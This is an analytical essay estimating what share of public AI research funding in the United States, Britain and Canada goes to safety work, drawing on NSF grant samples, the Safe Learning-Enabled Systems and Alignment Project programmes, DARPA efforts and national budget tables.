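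NIOSH kept its capacity for safety research longer than most agencies. It reported spending $9.8 million on this research in 2010 and $10.5 million in 2024, although inflation meant the later sum bought less. The institute's main job is to study workplace dangers, so it did not have to choose between safety and developing new materials. That purpose did not guarantee funding, however. The 2026 request included no money for NIOSH, and EPA's spending fell by three-quarters even though that agency exists to protect health and the environment.

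### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nanotechnology and AI differ most in private spending. According to the Congressional Research Service, the consulting firm Lux Research estimated that companies' spending on nanotechnology research worldwide overtook public spending only in 2010. Governments could therefore shape much of the field through their budgets during its first decade. In AI, companies build the most capable models and spend far more on them than the US government spends on AI research. Raising safety's share of public AI funding to 10% would therefore affect only a small part of all AI research.

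A toxicologist can buy carbon nanotubes and test them without the manufacturer's help, but university researchers depend on companies for access to the most capable AI models. Public funding for AI safety research may achieve little without that access.

Nanotechnology safety research also faced less competition for staff than AI safety research does. Toxicology was an established discipline before nanotechnology, with its own training and many other substances to study. When nanotechnology companies hired materials scientists, they did not usually take staff from toxicology laboratories.

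EPA, FDA and the workplace regulator needed the results of nanotechnology safety research to decide how existing laws applied to new materials, and they helped plan it. By contrast, the federal centre at NIST that tests AI models is not a regulator and cannot require a company to act on its findings.

Finally, test methods for nanomaterials stay useful for longer than tests for AI models. A reliable way to measure silver particles in water will still work in ten years. AI developers replace their models within months, and a test that is difficult for one model may be too easy for the next. Nanotechnology laboratories could keep using old methods when their funding fell, but an AI testing group that lost half its budget would soon learn little about the newest models from its tests.

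## How much US grant money for AI has gone to safety

Agencies that fund AI research do not have to report a safety figure every year, although agencies in the nanotechnology initiative did. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the official yearly account of federal computing research, gives the president's 2026 request for AI research as $2.8 billion. Agencies report their computing research under twelve categories, none of which is for safety. The description of the AI category mentions security, robustness and evaluation but gives no amounts for them, so calculating a safety share requires reading the grants.

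### A hand count of NSF grants, 2018 to 2022

Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists did this for NSF's computing directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research. They first searched NSF's public award database for nine terms, including "machine learning", "computer vision" and "RL" (reinforcement learning). They kept the search broad to avoid missing relevant grants, since they could discard irrelevant ones later. The search returned about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year.

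The analysts then picked 100 grants at random from each year, or 500 in all. They read the titles and abstracts and removed grants that were not about AI. They sorted the rest by main purpose into four kinds of trustworthy AI research, work that makes AI more capable, and applications of existing AI to other subjects. Finally, they estimated how much of the AI money went to each category.

| Main purpose | Share of the directorate's AI money |
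|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | about 6% |
| Interpretability | about 2% |
| Fairness | about 2% |
| Privacy | under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 |
| All four | about 10–15% a year |

The federation found no overall trend. During those years the government talked increasingly about trustworthy AI, and its national research strategies of 2016, 2019 and 2023 all made it a goal. If this change in language shifted any funding, the shift was too small for this method to detect.

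The 10–15% figure is too old to quote as the current share. The data end in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, and a comparable count for 2023 to 2026 is not easy to find.

### What a sample of 100 can detect

The federation asked readers to treat its estimates cautiously, and a short calculation shows why. The margin of error depends on how many of the 100 abstracts in a year's sample were really about AI. Assume that 60 were, and that seven of those 60 concerned trustworthy AI, which is 11.7%. If all grants were the same size, the usual 95% margin would be

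1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.117 × 0.883 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.081

The true share for that year could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 20%. Wilson's formula, which works better for small counts, gives 6% to 22%. The assumption of 60 AI grants has only a modest effect on the margin, which would be 10 percentage points with 40 grants and 7 with 80.

Pooling all five years gives 300 AI grants and, with the same 11.7% share, narrows the range to between 8% and 15%. The federation's average is therefore fairly reliable, but its yearly figures are not. The trustworthy share could have doubled from 10% in 2018 to 20% in 2022 without the difference between the two samples passing a standard significance test, so "no trend" means only that there was no dramatic trend.

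Estimates for the smaller categories are even less reliable, because 2% of a 60-grant sample is about one grant. If 2% of all the directorate's AI grants concerned interpretability, about three in ten samples of that size would include none. The rise in privacy research may amount to no grants in the first year's sample and four in the last year's, and all four would fall in the same year by chance about one time in eight. The federation dates the rise to around 2020 and could not explain it. If it was real, and the other three categories held steady at a combined 10%, the total should have risen from about 11% to 16%, a change that the noise in the yearly figures could easily hide.

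Grants also differ in size, which widens all these ranges because the federation was measuring money. If a sample had 59 grants of $500,000 and one of $5 million, the largest grant would make up 14% of the money, and its classification alone could double or halve the trustworthy share.

Reading all 1,000 abstracts for each year would remove the sampling error. A language model could now do a first sort in an afternoon and leave people to check the doubtful cases, though they would still disagree about some. The federation's analysts called many of their decisions judgement calls and did not report testing how often two readers would classify a grant the same way.

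### From the broad share to the narrow one

Nearly all alignment and evaluation research would fall under two of the federation's headings, robustness and interpretability, which together received about 8% of the money. The narrow share, which counts only work on alignment or dangerous behaviour, was therefore at most about 8%, unless the analysts filed some alignment work under capabilities. It must have been a good deal lower, because the robustness heading also includes ordinary reliability research.

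NSF's dedicated trustworthy-AI programmes received about $20 million of the agency's nearly $800 million a year for AI, or 2.5%. That is not the narrow share, because it includes Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, a programme entirely outside the narrow definition, and excludes any alignment work that ordinary grants may have funded.

The two sets of figures also suggest that safety money usually reaches researchers through ordinary competitions, with no funds set aside for it. If 10–15% held across all of NSF's AI funding, trustworthy AI received $80 million to $120 million a year, at least three-quarters of it through such competitions. Growth in NSF's general AI funding would then bring some growth in robustness research without any instruction from Congress, because many machine learning researchers propose such work anyway. It can't be counted on to do the same for narrow safety research,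 because far fewer applicants do that work.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF once set money aside for safety through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a joint programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker that has the risks of advanced AI as one of its main focuses, and Good Ventures is a foundation that works with it. The programme took a year to negotiate, according to the forum post *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*.

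NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $10 million in each of two years, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. For each round, NSF planned up to five grants of at most $800,000 and up to four of at most $1.5 million, which would total $10 million if all were awarded in full. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, contributed $5 million for NSF to pass on to research projects. The $20 million probably included this sum. If so, Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of the programme, and NSF's own share was about $7.5 million a year, or 0.9% of its AI funding.

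NSF's call made relabelling difficult. It excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy, which is how a team with an ordinary machine learning project might have tried to qualify. Applicants had to define in plain English what safety meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would test it. NSF would return any proposal missing a required section without review. Larger projects also had to include experiments on an actual system.

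The call was also open to safety research in the narrow sense. It listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a definition of misalignment, among the failures that developers must prevent, and it invited methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models. But it applied equally to power grids, hospital systems and self-driving cars.

In the first round, NSF made 11 awards totalling $10.9 million. Most of them funded work on machines that act in the physical world. Princeton researchers planned to build a supervisor that intervenes when a robot is about to do something unsafe, and a Virginia team planned to stress-test self-driving software with rare but realistic road situations. Only two projects were clearly aimed at generative AI. A Harvard group planned to look for mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended, and a team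 from UCLA and Illinois planned to develop ways to verify and enforce safety constraints on what a model generates.

*GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes one of the more typical projects, at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers first train a four-legged robot in many randomised environments so that it can handle problems they can foresee. Once the robot is in use, it recognises situations unlike any in its training, and the researchers use what it learns in the next round of design. A robot that slips on a patch of oil provides much more useful data than one that walks across a flat floor, and part of the project is to measure how much more. This is good robustness research, but it would not reveal whether a language model is deceiving its user.

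If the two generative AI projects received awards of average size, they got about $2 million in total, or 0.25% of a year's NSF funding for AI. This is a rough minimum for the narrow share in 2023. Other grants surely added something, but for the share to exceed 2%, they would have had to provide about seven times as much money for alignment and evaluation as the programme did.

The mix of winners probably reflects who was ready to apply. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop for the programme's grantees, says that most of them came from control theory, from the engineering of computer-controlled machines, or from formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software meets a specification. These people had worked on safety guarantees for years. To fill the gaps, the organisers had to invite specialists in language models and learning theory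 from outside the programme. The broad call attracted researchers whose work was already close to its topic, much as NIH's narrow calls did in Myers's study, and few of those researchers studied chatbots in 2023.

NSF made a second round of awards in 2024 and has since archived the programme. This doesn't necessarily mean the programme was cancelled, since the call had promised only two years of funding. But there was no third year under the call, and $5 million in outside funding did not make the programme a permanent part of the budget.

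Private money may well have helped to create the programme. The offer to pay a quarter of the cost gave NSF a reason to act, and the year of negotiation suggests that NSF would not have issued the same call on its own. How much research the offer added is less clear, because some of the control theorists might have won ordinary NSF grants for similar projects.

The grants were better protected than the programme. NSF planned them as standard grants, so a later budget cut does not reduce them, though NSF could still terminate one. According to FindGrants, one award that credits the partnership runs until July 2027, three and a half years after the last deadline. To protect the programme as well, a donor could offer money in yearly instalments, on condition that the agency renews its own contribution.

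NSF's AI institutes have lasted longer than the two-year call. One of them, led by the University of Maryland, specialises in trustworthy AI and was still funding new teams in August 2026 (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition for Trustworthy AI Research*). However, according to NITRD, federal agencies spent $118.5 million on the whole network of institutes in 2023 and planned only $69 million for 2024.

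Alur and colleagues argue that governments should pay for this research because companies find it hard to make money from safety and so give it a lower priority. The argument is strongest for work like proving that a power grid's controller will stay within safe limits, because the benefit is spread across everyone connected to the grid. It is weaker for preventing a chatbot from giving embarrassing or dangerous answers, since the company that sells the chatbot suffers some of the harm when it fails.

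### Safety research in the defence budget

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, has several programmes that fit the broad definition of safety. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes one that aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, so that people can verify a system's conclusions and follow its logic. Another, SABER, pays teams to attack military AI systems and find their weaknesses. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million SABER contract in early 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, and GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists another for $4.7 million.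 The two contracts total $8.6 million, less than one round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems funding.

AI Forge comes closer to the narrow definition. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead such a programme, and DARPA and NSF announced it about eleven months later. It has 15 research challenges in interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). The control work is recognisably alignment research. For this work, the two agencies want evidence that a model's behaviour stays within set bounds and can be audited, as well as groundwork for keeping human control over more capable future systems.

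The agencies worked with eight leading AI companies and more than 15 chief AI officers from defence and intelligence agencies to choose the challenges. They plan to revise the list every six months. They also intend to give university teams access to the companies' models and computing, which a $1 million NSF grant could not buy. DARPA (2026) says it does not want to duplicate commercial work, and hopes that companies will fund these subjects themselves once researchers have reduced the risk.

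It is not clear how much the government will spend, as DARPA's page, *AI Forge*, states no budget. In its request for information, DARPA described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, with several awards expected. Five awards a year in that range would cost $3.75 million to $15 million, compared with $10 million a year for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Universities sent nearly 130 responses, so interest is not the constraint, although responding takes far less effort than writing a proposal. The forum's website, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges or active projects.

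The definition of safety varies between programmes. AI Forge's third subject is resistance to attack, which the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call explicitly excluded. An analyst who used the NSF definition would leave out a third of AI Forge's subjects and all of SABER.

Calculating the share of DARPA's AI research funding that goes to safety also requires a total for that research, which the agency's budget is not organised to provide. Much of its basic research falls under a single budget line that HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* describes as covering "a wide range of scientific study". Totals for the whole Defense Department depend heavily on what is counted. GovWin's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* put the department's 2025 request for AI-related programmes at $20.9 billion, including more than $1 billion for buying equipment.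 NITRD's figure for AI research that year was $3.3 billion across all the agencies that report to it.

If CLARA, SABER and AI Forge together cost $30 million a year, which is only a guess, they would make up 0.14% of the larger total and 0.9% of the smaller one. DARPA's AI total is lower than both, so safety would make up a larger share of it. DARPA's safety programmes look substantial next to NSF's but may still be a small part of what the military spends on AI.

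### Counting papers instead of dollars

Publication counts are more recent than the federation's grant figures and cover the whole world. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, trained a machine learning model to find AI safety articles in a database of hundreds of millions of papers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. The number published each year roughly quadrupled over that period, but the rest of AI research also grew.

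Several differences could explain why ETO's figure is not close to the federation's 10–15%, even though ETO used a very broad definition. The federation studied grants from one American directorate, which funds a lot of basic computer science, while ETO's total includes papers from every country that apply AI in any discipline. The two definitions may also differ in how they count privacy and fairness research, and ETO warns that its model makes mistakes.

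Safety's share of papers and its share of grant money are not interchangeable. Paper counts measure output and include work that no government paid for. Google, for example, is among the three largest producers of safety papers. A theorist may also publish five papers on a grant that pays for one large experiment elsewhere. If safety papers cost less than average, a 2% share of papers corresponds to less than 2% of the money. ETO found that safety articles average 28 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles, which is mild evidence that the field's growth is not mostly relabelled work.

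### What federal records leave out

NSF's award records name the programme that funded each project, but this often reveals little about whether the project concerns safety. In 2025 the agency gave Cornell University $594,753 for research on controlling generative models. According to the abstract, the work will advance "the field of artificial intelligence safety", but AI Analytics' *RI* lists it under a general programme called Robust Intelligence. An analyst who counted only dedicated safety programmes would miss this grant. Searching abstracts for "safety" would find it, but would also return unrelated grants, such as those for safer roads and factories.

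Searching abstracts can miss safety work, because a project's full application may include a safety component that the abstract omits. The records also don't divide an award between its purposes. If a $1 million grant funds a model that is both more accurate and easier to interpret, whoever counts it must decide how much was for safety. The public description of a Safe Learning-Enabled Systems award doesn't separate NSF's money from Open Philanthropy's, so adding up these awards overstates public spending.

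Spending through AI Forge may be even harder to track, because a nonprofit will run the forum that funds its university projects. Federal databases may record a payment to the nonprofit without much detail about the research. The official AI totals also exclude classified programmes, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*.

For 2023, NITRD counted $1.9 billion in unclassified funding for research mainly about AI, or $3.1 billion including AI work within other subjects such as robotics and data analysis. A safety budget of $20 million would be about 1% of the first total and 0.6% of the second.

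NITRD could partly fix this by adding a safety category, as the nanotechnology initiative did in 2005. GAO's audits of that initiative suggest that agencies would misclassify around a sixth of the money. That error would be small compared with the present uncertainty, since defensible estimates of NSF's share under a narrow definition of safety range from a fraction of 1% to several per cent.

For now, outsiders have to rely on statements of intent. In its 2027 budget request, NSF says it will support research on the "interpretability, control and robustness of AI-based decision-making". This is one of about a dozen subjects listed, including computer vision, robotics and new kinds of hardware. NSF gives no sum, minimum or planned call for proposals for it, and could meet the commitment with a handful of grants it would have made anyway.

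Congress has used similar language before. In its 2024 spending legislation, it set no figure for AI at NSF but encouraged the agency to focus on transparency, interpretability and explainability, according to Rutgers (2025). Such wording can still help, because a programme officer who wants to fund an interpretability project can cite it to a sceptical superior. The three subjects NSF names in its 2027 request also closely match those of AI Forge, so the agency already has a programme to fund.

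The request is more specific about other subjects. NSF calls its AI institutes central to its fundamental AI research and says new money for them will go to AI for science and to combining AI with quantum computing. The plans do not include an institute for alignment or evaluation.

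## How much other governments have spent on AI safety

Safety's share of public AI funding is easier to calculate for Britain and Canada than for the United States, because both have safety institutes with published budgets. Official plans in 2025 allocated about 13% of Britain's main public AI research money for the next four years to safety. Canada's two recent AI packages allocated about 2%. Much of that gap arises because Canada's packages are mostly computing and business support, while the British total is mostly research programmes.

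### A flat safety budget beside a growing AI budget

UK Research and Innovation plans to spend £1,584 million on its AI programmes between 2026/27 and 2029/30. About 72% of this is for research on government and societal priorities, and the rest supports innovative companies. The science ministry planned to spend £60 million in each of those years on the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models and researches their risks (DSIT, 2025).

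The table counts the institute's whole budget as safety research in the narrow sense. The first share is that budget divided by total spending on UKRI's AI programmes and the institute. The second share also includes UKRI's spending on a national supercomputing service in Edinburgh in the total.

| £ million | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI's AI programmes | 244 | 363 | 455 | 524 |
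| AI Security Institute | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Safety share | 19.7% | 14.2% | 11.7% | 10.3% |
| Edinburgh supercomputing | 240 | 240 | 135 | 135 |
| Safety share including it | 11.0% | 9.0% | 9.2% | 8.3% |

UKRI's AI spending more than doubles over the period, but the institute gets none of the increase. Safety's marginal share is therefore zero, and its overall share falls by almost half. DSIT said the £60 million was the cost of maintaining the institute's current operations.

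The government changed this plan in October 2026, when it promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spends the money evenly over the last three years of the period, the share will fall from about 22% in 2027/28 to about 16% in 2029/30. The extra money would delay the decline but not prevent it, and new AI spending elsewhere would lower the later figures.

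The comparison cannot go back before 2026 because UKRI has reorganised its budget around outcomes and warns that the new allocations are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

The institute's budget is also an imperfect measure of Britain's spending on AI safety. It pays for some work outside the narrow definition, such as 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting financial markets, healthcare and other systems that are starting to use AI. More than 300 applicants sought these grants, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The budget also leaves out safety research that other public bodies fund. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has £1,220 million for all subjects over the four years, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its teams include experts in formal verification, or mathematical proofs about software, according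 to ARIA's *Funded projects*. If 5% of ARIA's budget went to safety research, which is only a guess, Britain's four-year share under the 2025 plan would rise from 13% to 16%.

### Safety within UKRI's own programmes

UKRI also funds safety research itself, but its current plans don't show how much. In June 2023 it committed £31 million to a consortium on responsible and trustworthy AI. That was 57% of a £54 million package, and the rest went to net-zero projects, two fellowships and small business studies, according to UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*. The 57% depends entirely on which grants officials chose to announce together, so it can't be used to estimate safety's share of UKRI's AI funding.

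UKRI's *AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework* makes responsible and trustworthy AI one of six priorities but gives no budget for it. The priority covers technical research on assurance, safety, explainability and bias, along with social measures for using AI responsibly. When UKRI announced the strategy, it did list funding for other work: up to £137 million for AI-enabled science, up to £250 million for cloud computing and £36 million for a supercomputer in Cambridge, all of which the government had already announced.

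One percent of UKRI's AI budget line is about £16 million, so UKRI could match the 2023 consortium's funding with 2% of the line, and it may well spend more. The framework also lists explainable AI and systems that keep a person involved in decisions under a different priority, technology development. Some of that research would count as trustworthy AI, so even a published sum for the "responsible and trustworthy" heading would understate the broad share.

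UKRI also says it will help the AI projects it funds to develop AI responsibly, with tools and training "mandated where appropriate". Such a requirement could reach a team that builds software for reading brain scans and would never apply for safety funding. The team's grant would still count as medical AI, so the requirement would not increase the recorded safety share. It would also produce little safety research if it required only a training course. UKRI's wording leaves officials to decide which projects must comply.

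### The Alignment Project

Britain's clearest example of government spending on alignment is the Alignment Project, a grant competition that the AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million. The first 60 grants went to projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

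OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, nearly half of the increase, so governments paid £21.4 million at most. They probably paid less, since Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and several charitable funders are also partners. The public partners include UKRI, ARIA and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. Adding the £27 million to the AI Security Institute's budget would count private and foreign money as British public spending, and would probably count some of the institute's own money twice.

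The competition drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 of them, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants went to fewer than 8% of all applicants and about 59% of those shortlisted.

These figures bear on whether alignment research is short of money or of people. The average grant was about £450,000, so funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost around £18 million more. That is a rough estimate of the promising work that went unfunded, and it is much smaller than one would guess from the 800 applications. It could be too high, because reviewers may have found serious faults in some full proposals, or too low, because a panel with £27 million to spend had little reason to shortlist hundreds of projects it couldn't fund.

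The funded projects include work in both computer science and economics. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone or pursue a hidden aim. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. For example, they are studying whether an AI system would behave better if it were made to forget certain things, which can't be done with human employees.

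A third project, at Stanford, tests a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach with current optimisers. The new one follows a known probability distribution, and the researchers will test whether they can use this to steer training towards aligned solutions. They will also test whether a related change to the model speeds up training and improves performance. The grant is hard to classify because faster training would help any AI developer. NSF's safety call excluded projects that improved safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy, so reviewers applying that rule would have had to decide which aim was the main one.

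The economists and the Stanford team suggest that a safety call can attract established researchers who bring methods they already use. It will take time to see whether they stay in the field, and the funding may not last long enough to encourage them to. The UK government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants, but unsuccessful applicants who planned to improve their proposals and try again have no date to work towards.

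### When "AI security" means using AI for security

The October 2026 package shows how much the label affects the share. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, put the whole package at over £600 million. HM Treasury listed four items under the heading "AI Security":

| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 |
| AI Security Institute | 120 |
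| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 |
| Total | 415 |

This total is 69% of £600 million. But the biosecurity initiative will use AI to detect biological threats, and pay for better surveillance and medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. The two cyber programmes will use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and defend against attacks. All three could protect people, but their main purpose isn't to find out whether AI systems are themselves dangerous. GAO's auditors objected to this kind of counting in the US nanotechnology programme, where NSF had classed water filters as research on the risks of nanotechnology.

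Only the institute's £120 million clearly fits the narrow definition of safety spending, which gives a share of just under 20%. That is still above the 13% in the 2025 plan, so the package favours safety by that definition. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the package includes an additional £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies.

### Canada's two packages

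In April 2024 Justin Trudeau, then Prime Minister of Canada, announced C$2.4 billion for AI (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). Of this, C$2 billion was for computing and C$50 million for a new Canadian AI Safety Institute. The rest supported start-ups, business adoption, retraining for workers and the enforcement of a proposed AI law. According to *Federal Budget 2024*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the computing money covered five years, and the 2021 budget had earmarked only C$40 million for computing capacity.

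Two years later, Mark Carney's government launched a new five-year strategy (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026) reported another C$50 million for the safety institute and C$700 million more for computing.

| C$ million | 2024 package | 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,405 | 2,300 |
| Computing | 2,000 | 700 |
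| Safety institute | 50 | 50 |
| Safety share | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Safety share without computing | 12.3% | 3.1% |

Safety's share of the whole package hardly changed, but its share of the non-computing money fell by three-quarters, because the government kept the safety institute's funding the same and put much more into business. The new strategy includes C$500 million for a regional AI programme and a C$500 million fund to invest in Canadian AI companies. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) also reported C$130 million for turning AI research into products, more than two and a half times what the safety institute received.

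The institute's new money is for technical research, tracking emerging risks and evaluating AI models, according to the Cultural Policy Hub, a research centre for arts policy. Most of this fits the narrow definition. The strategy also pays for roughly 70 more research posts at Canadian institutes. Some of these researchers may work on safety, so C$50 million is a minimum for safety research under the strategy.

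Canada's three federal research councils awarded C$936.8 million for AI-related work between 2017–18 and early 2024, or about C$134 million a year. This is a better measure of Canadian AI research than either of the totals above. If the institute spends its first C$50 million over five years, its C$10 million a year would be 7% of the combined annual spending. That share counts none of the councils' grants as safety research, though some surely paid for work on robustness or fairness.

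The 2024 package also comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. The government's list of its earlier AI spending, more than C$2 billion since 2016, includes no dedicated safety research programme. The 2024 package added about as much again and included the new institute. If only dedicated funding is counted, safety's share therefore rose from around zero to about 2% of new money during the largest expansion Canada had made. The true starting share was above zero because some ordinary research grants also funded safety work, but nobody appears to have counted those grants as the Federation of American Scientists did for NSF.

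*Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Canada's November 2026 budget added C$1 billion for using AI in government departments. This money should not count toward the 2026 total, because buying software for civil servants is not AI research. Including it would lower the safety share from 2.2% to 1.5%.

### What a supercomputer does to the share

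Computing purchases lower the share by a simple rule. If computing makes up a fraction *k* of all AI spending, and none of it counts as safety, then

share with computing = share without computing × (1 − *k*)

In Canada's 2024 package, *k* was 0.83, which reduced safety's share from 12.3% to 2.1%, although the safety institute had the same C$50 million either way. The rule also works in reverse, as the table of British spending shows. With the Edinburgh supercomputer included, Britain's safety share rises slightly in 2028/29, even though safety spending is flat and UKRI's AI programmes are growing, only because planned spending on the supercomputer drops by £105 million that year.

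There is a case for including computing in total AI spending when calculating safety's share. Governments choose between buying processors and paying researchers, and a country's decision to spend C$2 billion on computing and C$50 million on safety partly reflects its priorities. Excluding computing would leave out most of the money and hide that choice.

Safety researchers may also benefit from public spending on computing, since they often lack the processing time to test large models. If they used 5% of the capacity that Canada's C$2 billion paid for, their portion would be worth C$100 million, twice the institute's first budget. They would gain nothing if they couldn't get access. Records of who uses public supercomputers, and for what, would show how much safety research benefits more clearly than budget tables do.

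The most informative approach is to calculate the share both ways and to spread the cost of a machine over the years it is in use. Counting the whole cost in the year of purchase makes the share fall that year and recover afterwards, even if the research hasn't changed.

### Europe and China

The European Union's safety spending is harder to work out from a budget. An analyst would have to go through each work programme, add up the funding for calls on subjects such as robustness and transparency, and decide how much of each general AI call to include. Publication counts are easier to use for a rough comparison that also covers China, though they do not measure spending.

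Of the about 45,000 safety articles ETO counted, 30% had American authors, 18% had European authors and 12% had Chinese authors. That makes roughly 8,100 articles for Europe and 5,400 for China. Britain and Germany were among the five leading countries, so the European figure probably includes countries outside the European Union.

ETO also found signs that Chinese researchers contribute to a smaller share of safety articles than of AI articles overall. If so, safety's share of Chinese AI papers is below the worldwide figure of about 2%. ETO left out articles published only in Chinese, and including them could change the result in either direction. Tsinghua University in Beijing ranked fifth in the number of safety articles, and the other nine institutions in the top ten were American.

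### Which differences are real

| Case and period | Counted as safety | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's 2025 plan, 2026/27–2029/30 | Safety institute, £240m | UKRI's AI programmes plus institute, £1,824m | 13.2% |
| The same, with Edinburgh supercomputing | £240m | £2,574m | 9.3% |
| Britain's October 2026 package | Safety institute, £120m | Over £600m | Under 20% |
| Canada's 2024 package, mostly over five years | Safety institute, C$50m | C$2,405m | 2.1% |
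| Canada's 2026 strategy, five years | Safety institute, C$50m | C$2,300m | 2.2% |
| Canadian research grants plus institute, yearly average | Safety institute, C$10m | C$144m | 7% |
| Articles worldwide, 2018–2023 | Safety, very broadly defined | All AI articles | About 2% |

Safety gets two and a half times as large a share in Britain's 2025 plan as in Canada's packages if the British total includes only the part of UKRI's AI line that funds research on government and societal priorities. That part averages £283 million a year, and the British institute's £60 million is 17.5% of the two combined, compared with 7% in Canada. The full totals give a sixfold difference, but they include different things, so the narrower comparison is fairer. Some of the remaining gap may still reflect what each government labels as AI research.

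Britain also spends more in absolute terms, and differences in definition cannot explain that. Its institute has £60 million a year, not counting the October increase. Canada's would have at most C$20 million a year if its two C$50 million grants each covered five years and overlapped. A Canadian dollar is also worth much less than a pound.

The national shares are also not directly comparable with the 2.5% for NSF's dedicated programmes, because that figure excludes the federal centre that tests AI models. The British and Canadian figures count only the institutes' funding as safety funding, so excluding the institutes would reduce both shares to zero, even though UKRI and the Canadian councils fund some safety research through ordinary grants.

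## Fixed percentages for safety or other protected research

Britain and Canada gave their safety institutes fixed amounts of money, so safety's share of AI funding changes whenever the rest of the AI budget does. A percentage rule keeps the share constant, so the amount rises and falls with the AI budget.

Suppose a government spends $800 million a year on AI research, including $40 million on safety. It could reserve 5% of the budget for safety, promise $40 million a year, or promise whichever is larger.

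| AI budget, $ million | 5% rule | Fixed $40 million | Whichever is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 (5%) | 40 (6.7%) | 40 (6.7%) |
| 800 | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) |
| 1,600 | 80 (5%) | 40 (2.5%) | 80 (5%) |

In a funding surge, the 5% rule gives safety 5% of the new money even if officials have stopped thinking about safety. The rule doesn't protect safety funding from a cut. NSF, for example, must spend a fixed percentage of its research money on small businesses. When the administration proposed cutting the agency by 55%, NSF's planned spending on its main small-business programme fell by 57%, from $215.72 million in 2025 to $93.38 million in 2027. Promising the larger amount protects safety in both cases, but after a cut it leaves less for other AI researchers.

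The effect of a fixed percentage depends on the total it applies to. A 5 per cent requirement would have come to C$120 million for Canada's 2024 AI package, or C$20 million if computing were excluded. The C$50 million for the safety institute would have met the C$20 million requirement but not the C$120 million one.

Somebody also has to decide which projects count and what happens if an agency falls short. Four American rules handle this differently:

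| Protected research | Share | Base | If the agency falls short | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics of genome research | 5% | Genome institute's main appropriation | Allowed if the director certifies that too few proposals qualified | Law since 1993 |
| AIDS | About 10% | NIH's whole budget | No legal penalty | Ended in 2015 |
| Small businesses | 3.2%, plus 0.45% at the largest agencies | Research outside the agency's own laboratories | Small Business Administration monitors and reports to Congress | Runs to 2031 |
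| States with little NSF money | 16.5% in 2025 | NSF's research and education money, minus polar and facility costs | NSF must explain and plan to comply | Law since 2022 |

### Ethics research in the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to read all of human DNA. James Watson, who first led NIH's part of it, promised about 3% of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications before any law required this. Congress then set a higher figure in the *National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act of 1993*. *42 USC 285s* requires the director of NIH's genome institute to make available "not less than 5 percent" of its main appropriation for proposals to do such research. The rule is still in a recent text of *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, more than thirty years later.

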